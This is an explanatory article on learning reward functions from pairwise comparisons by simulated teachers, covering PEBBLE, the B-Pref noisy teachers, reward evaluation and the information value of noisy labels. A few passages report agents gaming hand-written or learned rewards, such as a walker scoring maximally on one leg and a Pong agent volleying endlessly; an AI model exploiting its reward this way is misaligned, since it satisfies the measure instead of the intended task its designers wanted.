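# Learning rewards from simulated teachers: perfect and noisy labels under a fixed query budget

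## How a reward is learned from a fixed number of comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent on a task whose goal nobody has managed to write as a formula. A teacher watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to several hundred or several thousand of these choices, and the agent trains on that function. Each choice takes the teacher time, so the number of choices is limited, and some of them may be wrong. Many experiments have studied how much the number of choices and the errors in them matter, and most of these experiments share one set-up.

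### Why learn a reward at all

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one. At each step it observes a state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action, such as applying forces to those joints. Its policy, nowadays a neural network, maps states to actions. The environment responds with a new state and a number called the reward. The sum of rewards over one run of the task, called an episode, is the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

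All of this assumes that someone has written the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is not clear what function of the robot's sensors would measure success. An agent trained on a rough approximation will often maximise the approximation without doing the job. Established benchmark tasks have the same problem. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that a simulated two-legged walker could get the maximum score from its hand-written reward while using only one leg. They trained it to walk on both legs using 200 human choices between clips.

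Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score directly. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge less than 1% of the agent's experience and trained a separate model to supply the reward for the rest. They asked people to compare clips because they found that consistent comparisons were much easier for people to give than consistent scores.

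A clip is called a segment in this literature and typically lasts 25 to 50 steps. A query is a pair of segments shown to the teacher, and the teacher's answer is a label. In most experiments the teacher is a program that computes its answers from a true reward hidden from the learner. Researchers therefore don't need people to provide labels, and they can use the true reward to score the trained agent.

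### The training loop

Training runs through the same steps many times:

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program cuts segments out of the stored behaviour and selects pairs of them.
3. The teacher labels each pair. Some designs also let the teacher declare a tie, or refuse a comparison, in which case the program discards the query.
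4. The program refits the reward model, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number, to all the labels so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model supplying the reward at every step.

The improved policy then produces new behaviour, from which the program draws new queries.

The choice of pairs in step 2 can be random or can favour pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on resampled versions of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those for which the three models' predictions differed most. The method is crude, and on some tasks it did worse than random choice.

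Collecting labels throughout training matters more. When the same researchers collected them all at the start, the agent later moved into situations that no label covered, where the reward model was unreliable. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. A fixed budget of queries therefore has to be spread across training, and the learner must decide when to ask for labels as well as which comparisons to ask about.

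### From a label to a reward

A label covers a whole segment, while the agent needs a reward at every step. The bridge between them is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for its sum over the steps of segment $\sigma$. The probability that the teacher prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^0)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^0))}}$$

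When the two sums are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap between them grows. Christiano and colleagues compared this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

Fitting means choosing the network's weights so that the labels the teacher actually gave become probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled pairs:

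$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if the teacher chose $\sigma^0$, and one half for a tie.

Suppose the current model gives segment A a total of 1.0 and segment B a total of 2.0. It then predicts that the teacher will choose A with probability 0.27. The teacher chooses A, so the loss on this pair is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Following the slope of the loss, the program raises A's total and lowers B's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, A rises to 1.37 and B falls to 1.63, the predicted probability of A becomes 0.43, and the loss drops to 0.84. A second step puts A ahead, at 1.65 against 1.35. If the teacher had chosen B, the first step would have moved the totals in the opposite direction, in proportion to only 0.27. A surprising label therefore changes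 the reward more than an expected one, and by the same amount whether the label is right or wrong.

In a real network, the program changes shared weights rather than the two totals directly, so one label also shifts the reward of every state that resembles those in A or B. A few hundred labels can therefore produce a reward for millions of steps, but one wrong label can also distort rewards outside its own pair. The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so adding a constant to the reward at every step changes nothing when the segments are equally long. A label also doesn't identify which of the 50 steps made a segment better; the model can only work that out by combining many comparisons.

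### PEBBLE, the standard learner

Most later work uses the version of this loop from PEBBLE (Lee and colleagues), which makes three changes intended to get more from each label.

In PEBBLE, the agent explores before it queries the teacher. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and comparing two clips of aimless movement yields little information. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent therefore trains on a substitute reward for novelty, the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. The agent learns to visit a wider range of the states it can reach, so the first queries compare different behaviours.

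The policy then trains with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from old experience as well as new. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step in a replay buffer and draws on it repeatedly. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from recent behaviour. These need far more interaction with the environment but work better when the reward keeps changing.

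A changing reward is a problem for SAC because the reward the model assigned to each stored step is out of date after the next batch of labels. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. In a test on a four-legged robot with 1,400 labels, Lee and colleagues found that this relabelling improved performance significantly, and that early exploration further improved both learning speed and final score.

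The reward model is small, consisting of three networks of three layers each, with outputs limited to a fixed range. By default, PEBBLE queries the pairs whose outcomes are hardest for the model to predict. This helped on the four-legged robot but not on the simpler walking and running tasks.

Five years on, PEBBLE is still the usual starting point. The review of earlier work in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) begins its account of online methods with PEBBLE, then lists successors that add better exploration, better-chosen queries or a filter for wrong labels. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses the PEBBLE loop as the base for its method of combining several teachers. This shared starting point makes results obtained with PEBBLE easy to compare with others, but it also means that much of what the field knows about labels comes from one family of learners.

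### The tasks and the budget

Preference studies mostly use two collections of simulated tasks. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) standardised a set of movement tasks so that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, which means returns run from 0 to 1,000 on every task. In the Cheetah task, for example, the reward is the forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1, so an agent that averages 5 metres per second scores about 500. The Walker task rewards an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. From this suite, preference studies mostly use Walker, Cheetah and the four-legged Quadruped.

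The other collection, *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. The reward at each step ranges from 0 to 10 and adds up parts for reaching, grasping and placing. Researchers report the success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task, because an arm can collect reward by reaching the object and hovering there without completing the task. The teacher still labels by the reward, so the labels and the success rate measure slightly different things.

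Results on Meta-World are also not comparable across versions, because its maintainers replaced the original reward functions with new ones, as *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) showed. On the pick-and-place task, the old reward reached about 1,200 on success, while the new one reaches 10. For preference learning, this is worse than a change of scale, because a simulated teacher that uses a different reward may give different labels.

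The query budget is the total number of labels allowed in one training run. At regular intervals, training pauses for a session in which the teacher answers a batch of queries and the program refits the reward. The settings below come from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that many later studies follow. The PEBBLE team created it with one other colleague.

| Task | Steps per segment | Steps between sessions | Budget (labels per session) |
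|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 20,000 | 500 (50), 1,000 (100) or 2,000 (200) |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 30,000 | 500 (50), 1,000 (100) or 2,000 (200) |
| Button Press, Sweep Into | 25 | 5,000 | 10,000 (50) or 20,000 (100) |

A budget of 500 labels on Walker means ten sessions of 50, spread over roughly the first 200,000 steps. After that the reward model gets no new labels, however long the agent trains. The 500 pairs contain at most 50,000 steps of behaviour, the equivalent of 50 episodes. The human labellers in Christiano et al. needed three to five seconds per query. At that pace 500 labels take 25 to 42 minutes, while the 20,000 labels of the larger robot-arm budget would take 17 to 28 hours. Budgets that look similar on a chart can therefore differ considerably in how feasible they are for a person to label.

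Recent studies use budgets in the same range on the movement tasks. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* varies the budget on Walker from 500 to 5,000 queries. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) uses 1,000 queries for Walker, in batches of 100, and 4,000 for Quadruped, in batches of 400.

### How to tell whether the learned reward is any good

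The usual answer is to look at the agent. The researcher takes the policy that trained alongside the reward model, runs it, and adds up the true reward. To make tasks and algorithms comparable, Lee and colleagues divide this by what the same kind of algorithm achieves with direct access to the true reward:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on labels}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the true reward}}$$

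If an agent trained on the learned reward scores 720 and one trained on the true reward scores 900, the normalised return is 0.8. The ratio can exceed 1. With 1,400 labels, Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better on simulated robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually leads to success.

Most studies report only return or success rate. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explained in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* why return is a poor measure of the learned reward. A low return may mean that the reward is wrong or that the training algorithm failed to maximise a correct one. A high return can also come from a wrong reward. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the model has learned to rank them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and gets the highest return. If the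 way to A is blocked, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Normalising the return only partly resolves the ambiguity of a low return, because it allows for tasks that are hard under any reward but not for instability caused by a reward that changes during training.

A more direct check is accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often the reward model agrees with the teacher on labelled pairs that were not used to fit it. Christiano and colleagues held out 1/e of the pairs (about 37%) for each reward model and used them to control overfitting. The check is easy to run, but it covers only the kinds of behaviour in those pairs. Errors in the teacher's labels also affect the score. If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect reward model will score about 90%. With a simulated teacher, the researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the model against the true ranking.

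Comparing the learned reward with the true one, number by number, sounds simpler than it is, because very different functions can call for identical behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes nothing about which policy is best. Nor does potential shaping, which pays the agent for moving to a state with a higher "potential" and charges it for moving back. Gleave and colleagues devised a measure that ignores both, the EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first brings each reward into a standard form that cancels any shaping:

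$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, and the average is over randomly drawn states $S$, $S'$ and actions $A$. The distance between two rewards is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their standardised versions over a sample of transitions. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward, provided the sample covers the transitions that matter.

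That proviso matters. One test used a reward that was correct everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from a random policy, yet agents trained on it failed badly. On a sample that mixed random and expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.397, which revealed the fault. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies another problem, which is that the standard form of the distance evaluates the learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

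In the same maze experiments, two rewards learned from demonstrations by a different method had a problem that did not show in the original agent scores. The policies that came with these rewards scored about −5, as good as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27 and −31. A new agent trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored −5.6. That reward also had a far smaller EPIC distance, 0.07 against 0.57 and 0.78.

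Rewards learned from comparisons do not always train a new agent well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made retraining their main test. They froze the reward model, used it to train a new agent from random weights, and scored that agent on the true reward, as Ibarz and colleagues had earlier done on Atari games. On a simulated running task, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training raised the original agent's return, the measure that nearly everyone reports, but made retrained agents worse. They hypothesize that a skilled agent fills the queries with good running, so the reward model sees few examples of the clumsy movement with which every new agent begins. A simpler grid task did not show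 the same trend.

How long the new agent trains can also matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that retrained agents were near-optimal on simulated traffic control, pandemic response and glucose monitoring. On the glucose task, however, performance fell once training ran well beyond the length used when the reward was learned.

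## The perfect simulated teacher and its flawed versions

A simulated teacher adds up the true reward in each of two segments and returns a label. The perfect version, the oracle, always picks the segment with the larger sum. The flawed versions use the same rewards but are programmed to answer partly at random, flip some answers, give most weight to the end of a segment, or decline to choose. Lee and colleagues defined the standard set in B-Pref, and many later experiments on noisy labels use one or more of these teachers.

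### Why researchers simulate the teacher

One reason to use a simulated teacher is to save time. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. At a human labeller's pace, ten runs with the larger robot-arm budget would take 167 to 278 hours for one algorithm on one task, while a program answers at once. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) cites the cost of experiments with people and describes oracle rewards as the standard substitute. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) gives scalability and reproducibility as its reasons. Its largest dataset contains every possible pairing of 324 recorded runs, or 52,326 comparisons.

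Human labels are hard to reproduce because people tire, change their minds and get better at the task. When two algorithms are tested with different labellers, a difference in results may come from the labellers. A simulated teacher applies the same rule in every run, and a researcher can change one of its properties while holding the rest fixed.

Because the researcher knows the true reward, they can count the wrong labels as well as score the agent. Lee and colleagues point out that with human labellers, nobody has access to the reward function behind the choices.

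### What the oracle assumes

Christiano and colleagues tested their method with human contractors and with a program that immediately chose the clip with the higher true reward. Replacing a person with such an oracle requires several assumptions about that person.

The perfect simulated teacher judges a clip by the plain sum of its rewards. A stumble lowers that sum by the same amount whether it comes at the start of the clip or at the end. Christiano and colleagues interpret this as treating the human as indifferent to when things happen. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done.

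The oracle also detects any difference in reward, however small, so a reward sum of 40.01 always beats 40.00, although no viewer could tell the clips apart. The designs differ when the sums are exactly equal. Christiano and colleagues' oracle declares a tie, which was fairly common in Atari games because many clips there contain no reward. B-Pref's formula picks the second segment.

The oracle's answers depend only on the reward. The simulated walker that got the maximum score while using only one leg would never lose a comparison to one that used both. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives the full Walker reward, which stops rising at a forward speed of 1 metre per second. The oracle therefore has no basis for choosing between an upright walker at that speed and one going twice as fast.

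Most true rewards also depend only on the current state and action, while a person watching a clip remembers how it began. To imitate this, *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling* used oracles whose rewards depend on earlier events.

The learner's Bradley-Terry model also doesn't match the oracle, because it treats every choice as partly random and the oracle's choices are deterministic. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the learner can still fit them. Multiplying the learned reward by a large constant makes every predicted choice almost certain, so the model can match the oracle's behaviour as closely as needed.

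### B-Pref's teacher, line by line

B-Pref uses a single program for all its teachers. The program has five settings: the rationality constant β, a discount γ, an error rate ε, and two thresholds, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ and $\delta_{\text{equal}}$. For each pair of segments it goes through four steps:

1. Skip test. If even the better segment earns less than $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the program returns no label. This imitates a person who sees the desired behaviour in neither clip and wants to discard the query.
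2. Tie test. If the two sums differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the program returns a tie.
3. Random choice. Otherwise the program picks a segment at random, with odds that favour the better one.
4. Accidental flip. With probability ε, the program reverses the choice it has just made.

The odds in the third step come from this formula:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(\sigma^1) - G(\sigma^0))}}, \qquad G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

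$H$ is the number of steps in the segment and $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$. $G$ is the plain sum of these rewards when γ is 1, while a lower γ leaves the last step at full weight and gives less weight to steps the earlier they occur. When β is 0, the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and as β grows, the probability of picking the better segment approaches 1. When β and γ are both 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that the learner fits, with the true reward in place of the learned one.

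The program first tests for skips and ties, using undiscounted sums even for a teacher that discounts. The flip comes later and applies only to a choice, so the program never turns a tie or a skipped query into a wrong answer.

### The six teachers and their settings

The Oracle sets β to infinity, γ to 1, and ε and both thresholds to 0. Each of the other five changes one of these values:

- Stoc, the stochastic teacher, sets β to 1.
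- Mistake sets ε to 0.1.
- Myopic sets γ to 0.9.
- Skip uses a positive $\delta_{\text{skip}}$.
- Equal uses a positive $\delta_{\text{equal}}$.

Lee and colleagues give Mistake's error rate as 0.1 in the body of the paper, but their appendix lists it as ε = 0. The zero is almost certainly a misprint, because it would make Mistake identical to Oracle, and the paper reports much worse results for Mistake. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method that filters and flips suspicious labels, also cites B-Pref as having tested a corruption rate of 10%.

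Skip and Equal need thresholds that make sense on every task, and a fixed number would not, because tasks pay rewards on different scales. Lee and colleagues therefore tie the threshold to the agent's current performance:

$$\delta = \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1$$

$T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average return of the current policy. The product of the first two factors is the return of a typical segment at that point in training, so the threshold is a tenth of that return and rises as the agent improves. On Walker, with 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is 0.5 when the agent's average return is 100 and 4 when it is 800. Two segments whose returns differ by 2 therefore produce a clear preference early in training but count as a tie later.

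Changing one setting at a time lets a researcher isolate the effect of each flaw. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a real person may not match any single flaw, and note that the same program can combine several. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined the flaws in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They adapted the five flawed teachers to a setting in which users mark single clips as good or bad, and drew one of the five flaws at random for every label. Their two noise levels changed 16% and 28% of the labels. Cheng and colleagues instead concentrated on Mistake, with error rates up to 0.3, and left Stoc out of their list of B-Pref's noisy teachers.

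### One pair through all six

For example, two 50-step segments from Walker, A and B, might have true rewards of 40 and 38. If the agent's average return is 800, the threshold for Skip and Equal is 4.

Oracle and Skip both choose A, Skip because A's 40 is far above 4. Equal declares a tie because the gap of 2 is smaller than 4. Stoc chooses A with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, and Mistake chooses A with probability 0.9. A teacher with the flaws of both Stoc and Mistake chooses A with probability 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 0.80.

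Myopic's answer depends on when the rewards came. With a discount of 0.9, the last 10 of the 50 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step counts for less than a hundredth of the last. Suppose the rewards were as follows:

| | Steps 1–40 | Steps 41–50 | Plain sum | Myopic's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0.9 per step | 0.4 per step | 40 | 5.7 |
| Segment B | 0.7 per step | 1.0 per step | 38 | 8.9 |

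The Walker formula gives an upright walker a reward of 0.9 at 0.88 metres per second and 0.4 at 0.28. Segment A shows a good walk that nearly stops at the end, while segment B shows a slower walk that reaches full speed. The Myopic teacher prefers B, and it picks B every time because its β is infinite.

The six teachers differ more clearly on other pairs. The table adds a pair with a large gap and a pair in which both segments are poor, with the threshold still at 4. Each entry is the teacher's answer or its probability of choosing the better segment.

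| Teacher | 40 against 38 | 40 against 10 | 3 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | better segment | better segment | better segment |
| Stoc | 0.88 | almost 1 | 0.88 |
| Mistake | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Skip | better segment | better segment | no label |
| Equal | tie | better segment | tie |
| Myopic | depends on timing | depends on timing | depends on timing |

### Which pairs each teacher gets wrong

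Stoc and Mistake have almost the same error rate on the first pair because its gap is close to 2.2, where both err 10% of the time. Stoc errs more often on closer pairs, up to half the time when the sums are equal, and less often on wider ones. At a gap of 10 it makes about one error in 22,000 answers, while Mistake still makes one in ten. Stoc's errors therefore do limited damage to the ranking, since they mostly swap segments of nearly equal value. Mistake is as likely to prefer a fallen walker to a good one as to misjudge two similar gaits.

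Christiano and colleagues had already suspected that people make errors of the second kind, with some constant chance of a wrong answer however obvious the right one is. They built this into their learner by assuming that 10% of answers are uniformly random. Half of random answers are right by chance, so this corresponds to an error rate of 5%, half that of Mistake.

Errors on easy pairs are especially disruptive, because surprising labels move the learned reward most. If the learned totals for two segments already differ by 5 in the right direction, a flipped label moves them about 148 times as much as a correct one. Cao and colleagues add that no reward function can explain the labels that Mistake produces. Suppose segment A is better than B and B is better than C. Mistake then picks the better segment 90% of the time in all three pairings. To predict 90% for A over B, their learned totals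 must differ by 2.2, and so must those of B and C. The gap between A and C is then 4.4, which predicts that A wins 99% of the time, but Mistake still picks A only 90% of the time. Stoc avoids this conflict because the true reward predicts the right frequencies.

Myopic errs systematically, always in favour of the segment that ends better. Asking Stoc or Mistake the same question several times and taking the majority answer would remove most of their errors, but Myopic would repeat the same answer. Myopic can also be wrong when the two segments' total rewards are far apart. A walker that earns full reward for 40 steps and then nothing for 10 has a sum of 40, and one that earns nothing for 40 steps and then full reward for 10 has a sum of 10, yet Myopic prefers the second. When the reward is steady within each segment, discounting doesn't change which one is preferred, so Myopic agrees with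 Oracle. The flaw also matters less in shorter segments. In the 25-step segments that B-Pref uses for the robot arm, the last 10 steps carry 70% of the weight, but they make up 40% of the segment, compared with 20% of a 50-step segment.

Skip and Equal withhold detail from the learner, but they never label the worse segment as the better one. Equal labels two segments as equally good when one is slightly better, and Skip removes comparisons between two bad segments. In B-Pref's pseudocode, each session draws a fixed number of pairs and does not replace the skipped ones, so Skip also leaves the learner with fewer labels. In B-Pref's experiments, the learners did reasonably well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake.

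None of the six teachers has an error rate that depends on anything in the clips other than their rewards. Li and colleagues add this dependence by replacing the constant ε with a function of the two clips.

### Why β = 1 does not mean the same thing on every task

The Mistake teacher with ε = 0.1 gives wrong labels 10% of the time in every task. The Stoc teacher with β = 1 has no fixed error rate, because β appears in its formula only as a multiplier of the reward gap. Multiplying every reward in a task by 10 therefore changes the labels exactly as raising β from 1 to 10 would, even though the task and its best policy stay the same.

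The maximum reward per step is ten times higher on the robot-arm tasks than on Walker. A 50-step segment on Walker can earn up to 50, and a 25-step segment on the arm tasks can earn up to 250. If one segment in a pair is better by 1% of the maximum, the gap on Walker is 0.5 and Stoc picks the wrong segment 38% of the time. On the arm tasks, the gap is 2.5 and the error rate is 8%. If the gap is 5% of the maximum, the error rates are 8% on Walker and about 4 in a million on the arm tasks.

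The shape of the reward adds to this. In Cao and colleagues' Button Press formula, the arm earns at most 2 per step for approaching the button and up to 8 more per step once the button is pressed. One extra step with the button pressed can therefore create a gap of 8, which reduces Stoc's error rate to 0.03%. One extra good step on Walker is worth at most 1, and a gap of 1 leaves an error rate of 27%. Meta-World's original rewards for the pick-and-place task are much larger, so a teacher with β = 1 would be close to an oracle on most pairs.

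Lee and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of Skip and Equal for differences in reward scale, but kept β at 1 on every task. If an algorithm handles Stoc well on the robot arm and badly on Walker, the reason may be that the arm's labels contained fewer errors. Dividing the rewards by a typical segment's total reward before applying β would make the teacher more comparable across tasks. Reporting the share of wrong labels would also help, and a researcher with access to the true reward can count them.

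Even on one task, the share of wrong labels can depend on which pairs the learner asks about. Lee and colleagues found that Equal declares more ties when PEBBLE selects hard-to-predict pairs than when it picks pairs at random, so the selected segments must be closer in true reward. Stoc is least reliable on such pairs, so a learner that looks for informative comparisons will tend to get more wrong answers from Stoc than one that picks pairs at random. With Mistake, the error rate stays at 10% either way.

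## What theory says a noisy label is worth

The Mistake teacher's labels are the easiest noisy labels to analyse because their error rate ε is constant. Two short calculations show how much one of these labels is worth.

### The information in one label

Suppose a learner has no idea which of two segments is better. It lacks one bit of information, the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, and an oracle's label supplies that bit. A label from the Mistake teacher leaves some doubt, which information theory measures as entropy:

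$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

At ε = 0.1 the two terms of H(ε) are 0.33 and 0.14. The learner still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the label has supplied 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In general, a label supplies 1 − H(ε) bits, which is 0.28 at ε = 0.2, 0.12 at 0.3, 0.03 at 0.4, and 0 at 0.5, where the label is as likely to be wrong as right.

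One wrong label in ten therefore removes almost half the information. The loss is this large because the learner doesn't know which labels are wrong. A teacher who left one query in ten unanswered and got the rest right would still supply 0.9 bits per query.

These figures set a minimum number of labels for a given task. One hundred segments can be ordered in 100! ways, and identifying the right order takes about 525 bits. To rank the segments, a learner therefore needs at least 525 oracle labels, about 990 labels at ε = 0.1, or about 4,400 at ε = 0.3, however well it chooses its pairs.

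Any label is worth less when the learner is already fairly sure of the answer, and noise then removes a larger fraction of the label's value. If the learner is 90% sure that segment A is better, an oracle's label supplies 0.47 bits, while a label with ε = 0.1 supplies 0.21 bits.

### How many extra labels it takes to average out the errors

The second calculation concerns estimates that pool many labels. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly the true reward favours speed. For each of many random pairs, the researcher scores +1 if the teacher picked the faster segment and −1 if the teacher picked the slower one, then averages the scores. With an oracle, the average approaches some value $m$. The Mistake teacher reverses each score with probability ε, so the average approaches

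$$(1-\varepsilon)\,m - \varepsilon\,m = (1-2\varepsilon)\,m$$

Dividing the result by 1 − 2ε recovers $m$, but also multiplies the random error of the average by 1/(1 − 2ε). Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, restoring the original precision takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

| Error rate ε | Information per label (bits) | Factor by which the labels must grow | Clean labels that match 1,000 noisy ones |
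|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.6 | 640 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 360 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 25 | 40 |

The factor is accurate when $m$ is close to zero and somewhat too low otherwise. If the oracle would pick the faster segment 80% of the time, $m$ is 0.6, and an error rate of 0.1 multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.9 instead of 1.6.

A learner can average out label noise without asking the same question repeatedly. At ε = 0.1, three answers about one pair supply 0.86 bits in total, while one answer about each of three unrelated pairs supplies up to 1.59 bits. Spreading the labels is better as long as different pairs give information about the same unknown quantity, as they do when the reward depends on a few features such as speed and posture. If a real learner pools its labels this efficiently, 1,000 labels from a Mistake teacher with ε = 0.1 should train an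 agent about as well as 640 labels from an oracle.

### What a perfect teacher cannot convey

Flipping labels at random only destroys information. The Stoc teacher's errors are different, because they are more frequent on close pairs. If three segments are worth 10, 9 and 1, an oracle always prefers the first to either of the others. Stoc with β = 1 prefers 10 to 9 only 73% of the time, and from that frequency the learner can calculate the gap:

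$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what each kind of choice reveals about the reward when the number of labels is unlimited. Perfect choices never reveal the scale of the reward. On some tasks they reveal only the order of the rewards for single steps and which of those rewards are zero. Noisy choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known β reveal the exact reward of every step that can occur. The noisy teacher is therefore more informative when labels are unlimited.

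Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on infinite data and on the precise form of the noise. It also requires comparisons between segments of different lengths to determine any constant added to the reward at every step. Large reward gaps are also hard to measure in practice. Stoc prefers a segment with total reward 1 to one with total reward 9 about once in 3,000 choices, so a learner would need many thousands of answers about that one pair to estimate its gap.

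A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, and that missing information can change which behaviour is best. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) gives an example with two actions. One always leads to a middling outcome, and the other is a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes. A perfect teacher ranks the three outcomes correctly. Rewards of 0.5 for the best outcome, 0 for the middling one and −1 for the worst fit that ranking and make the safe action better, because the gamble averages −0.25. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit it equally well but make the gamble better, at an average of 0.25. Since both sets of rewards fit the teacher's labels, collecting more of those labels can't show which action is better.

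A random teacher settles it only if the learner knows the formula behind the choices. In another example from the same paper, a teacher prefers the best outcome to the middling one 70% of the time, the middling to the worst 80%, and the best to the worst 90.3%. The logistic formula explains these frequencies with rewards of 0.85, 0 and −1.39. A formula made of straight lines explains them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. If the gamble leads to the best outcome with probability 0.61, it averages about −0.02 under the first set of rewards and 0.005 under the second, so the best action differs. (Wang and colleagues print the gamble's two probabilities the other way round, which would make the safe action best under both.)

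This problem is smaller in simulated robot tasks, because their rewards add up over the steps of a segment. Suppose one segment has 30 fast steps and 20 steps of standing still, and the other has 50 steps at a moderate speed. If standing still earns zero, the oracle's choice shows whether 30 fast steps are worth more than 50 moderate ones. Many such comparisons narrow down the ratios between step rewards, even though each label only ranks two segments.

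### What the Bradley-Terry fit does with each teacher

The learner described earlier fits the Bradley-Terry formula to whatever labels it gets. Stoc is the only standard teacher whose choices follow that formula. With enough Stoc labels, each learned gap approaches β times the true gap.

Oracle labels have no best fit, because once the model ranks every pair correctly, scaling up its rewards always reduces the loss. If the learned gap for a pair is 2 in the right direction, the loss on that pair is 0.13. Doubling every learned reward raises the gap to 4 and lowers the loss to 0.02, and doubling again lowers it to 0.0003. The learned rewards therefore keep growing for as long as training continues. PEBBLE prevents this by limiting the network's output. If each step's output lies between −1 and 1, two 50-step segments can differ by at most 100. Within such a limit, training still acts most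 strongly to widen the smallest learned gaps, so it tends to exaggerate small differences in true reward and compress large ones.

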